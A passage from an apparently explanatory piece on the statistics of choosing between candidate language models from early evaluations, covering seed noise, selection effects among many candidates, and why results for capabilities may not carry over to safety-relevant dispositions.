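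Having many candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point from seeds and 1.26 points from sampling error. The top scorer would look about 2.5 points better than average by luck. A developer should test the apparent winner again with new seeds and new questions before trusting the size of its lead.

### What carries over to dispositions

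All scores are subject to noise, so large differences are probably easier to predict for dispositions too. But the amount of variation between seeds may differ from that on capability benchmarks. Gender bias was the closest thing to a disposition that van der Wal and colleagues measured, and its scores varied a lot between seeds. The team attributes this to unreliable tests with few or poorly written items, not to real differences in bias. Many safety tests are also small, so a developer should measure the seed variation on the test they plan to use instead of assuming the 1 or 2 points typical of capability benchmarks.

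The success rates are even less likely to carry over. Fine-tuning for a capability mostly builds on what the base model can already do, and every candidate is supposed to improve. Safety training works against the behaviour that the early test measures. It can bring all the candidates close to zero or improve the worst one most, as in the sign reversals found with misaligned documents and toxic data. A small change to the post-training data can also greatly alter a disposition while leaving the model's knowledge intact. A success rate of 70% to 80% is therefore probably optimistic for a base-model test of dispositions when the candidates are close together, though nobody has measured the rate.

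A team could measure how often an early measure picks the better model without doing 50 pretraining runs. It could make 20 midtraining variants of one base model, score them early, and then give them all the same full post-training. A measure no better than chance would get between about 34% and 66% of the 190 pairs right in 95% of such experiments, so one that got 80% right would clearly be better than chance. The post-training would be the expensive part, and the result would apply only to that base model and that recipe.
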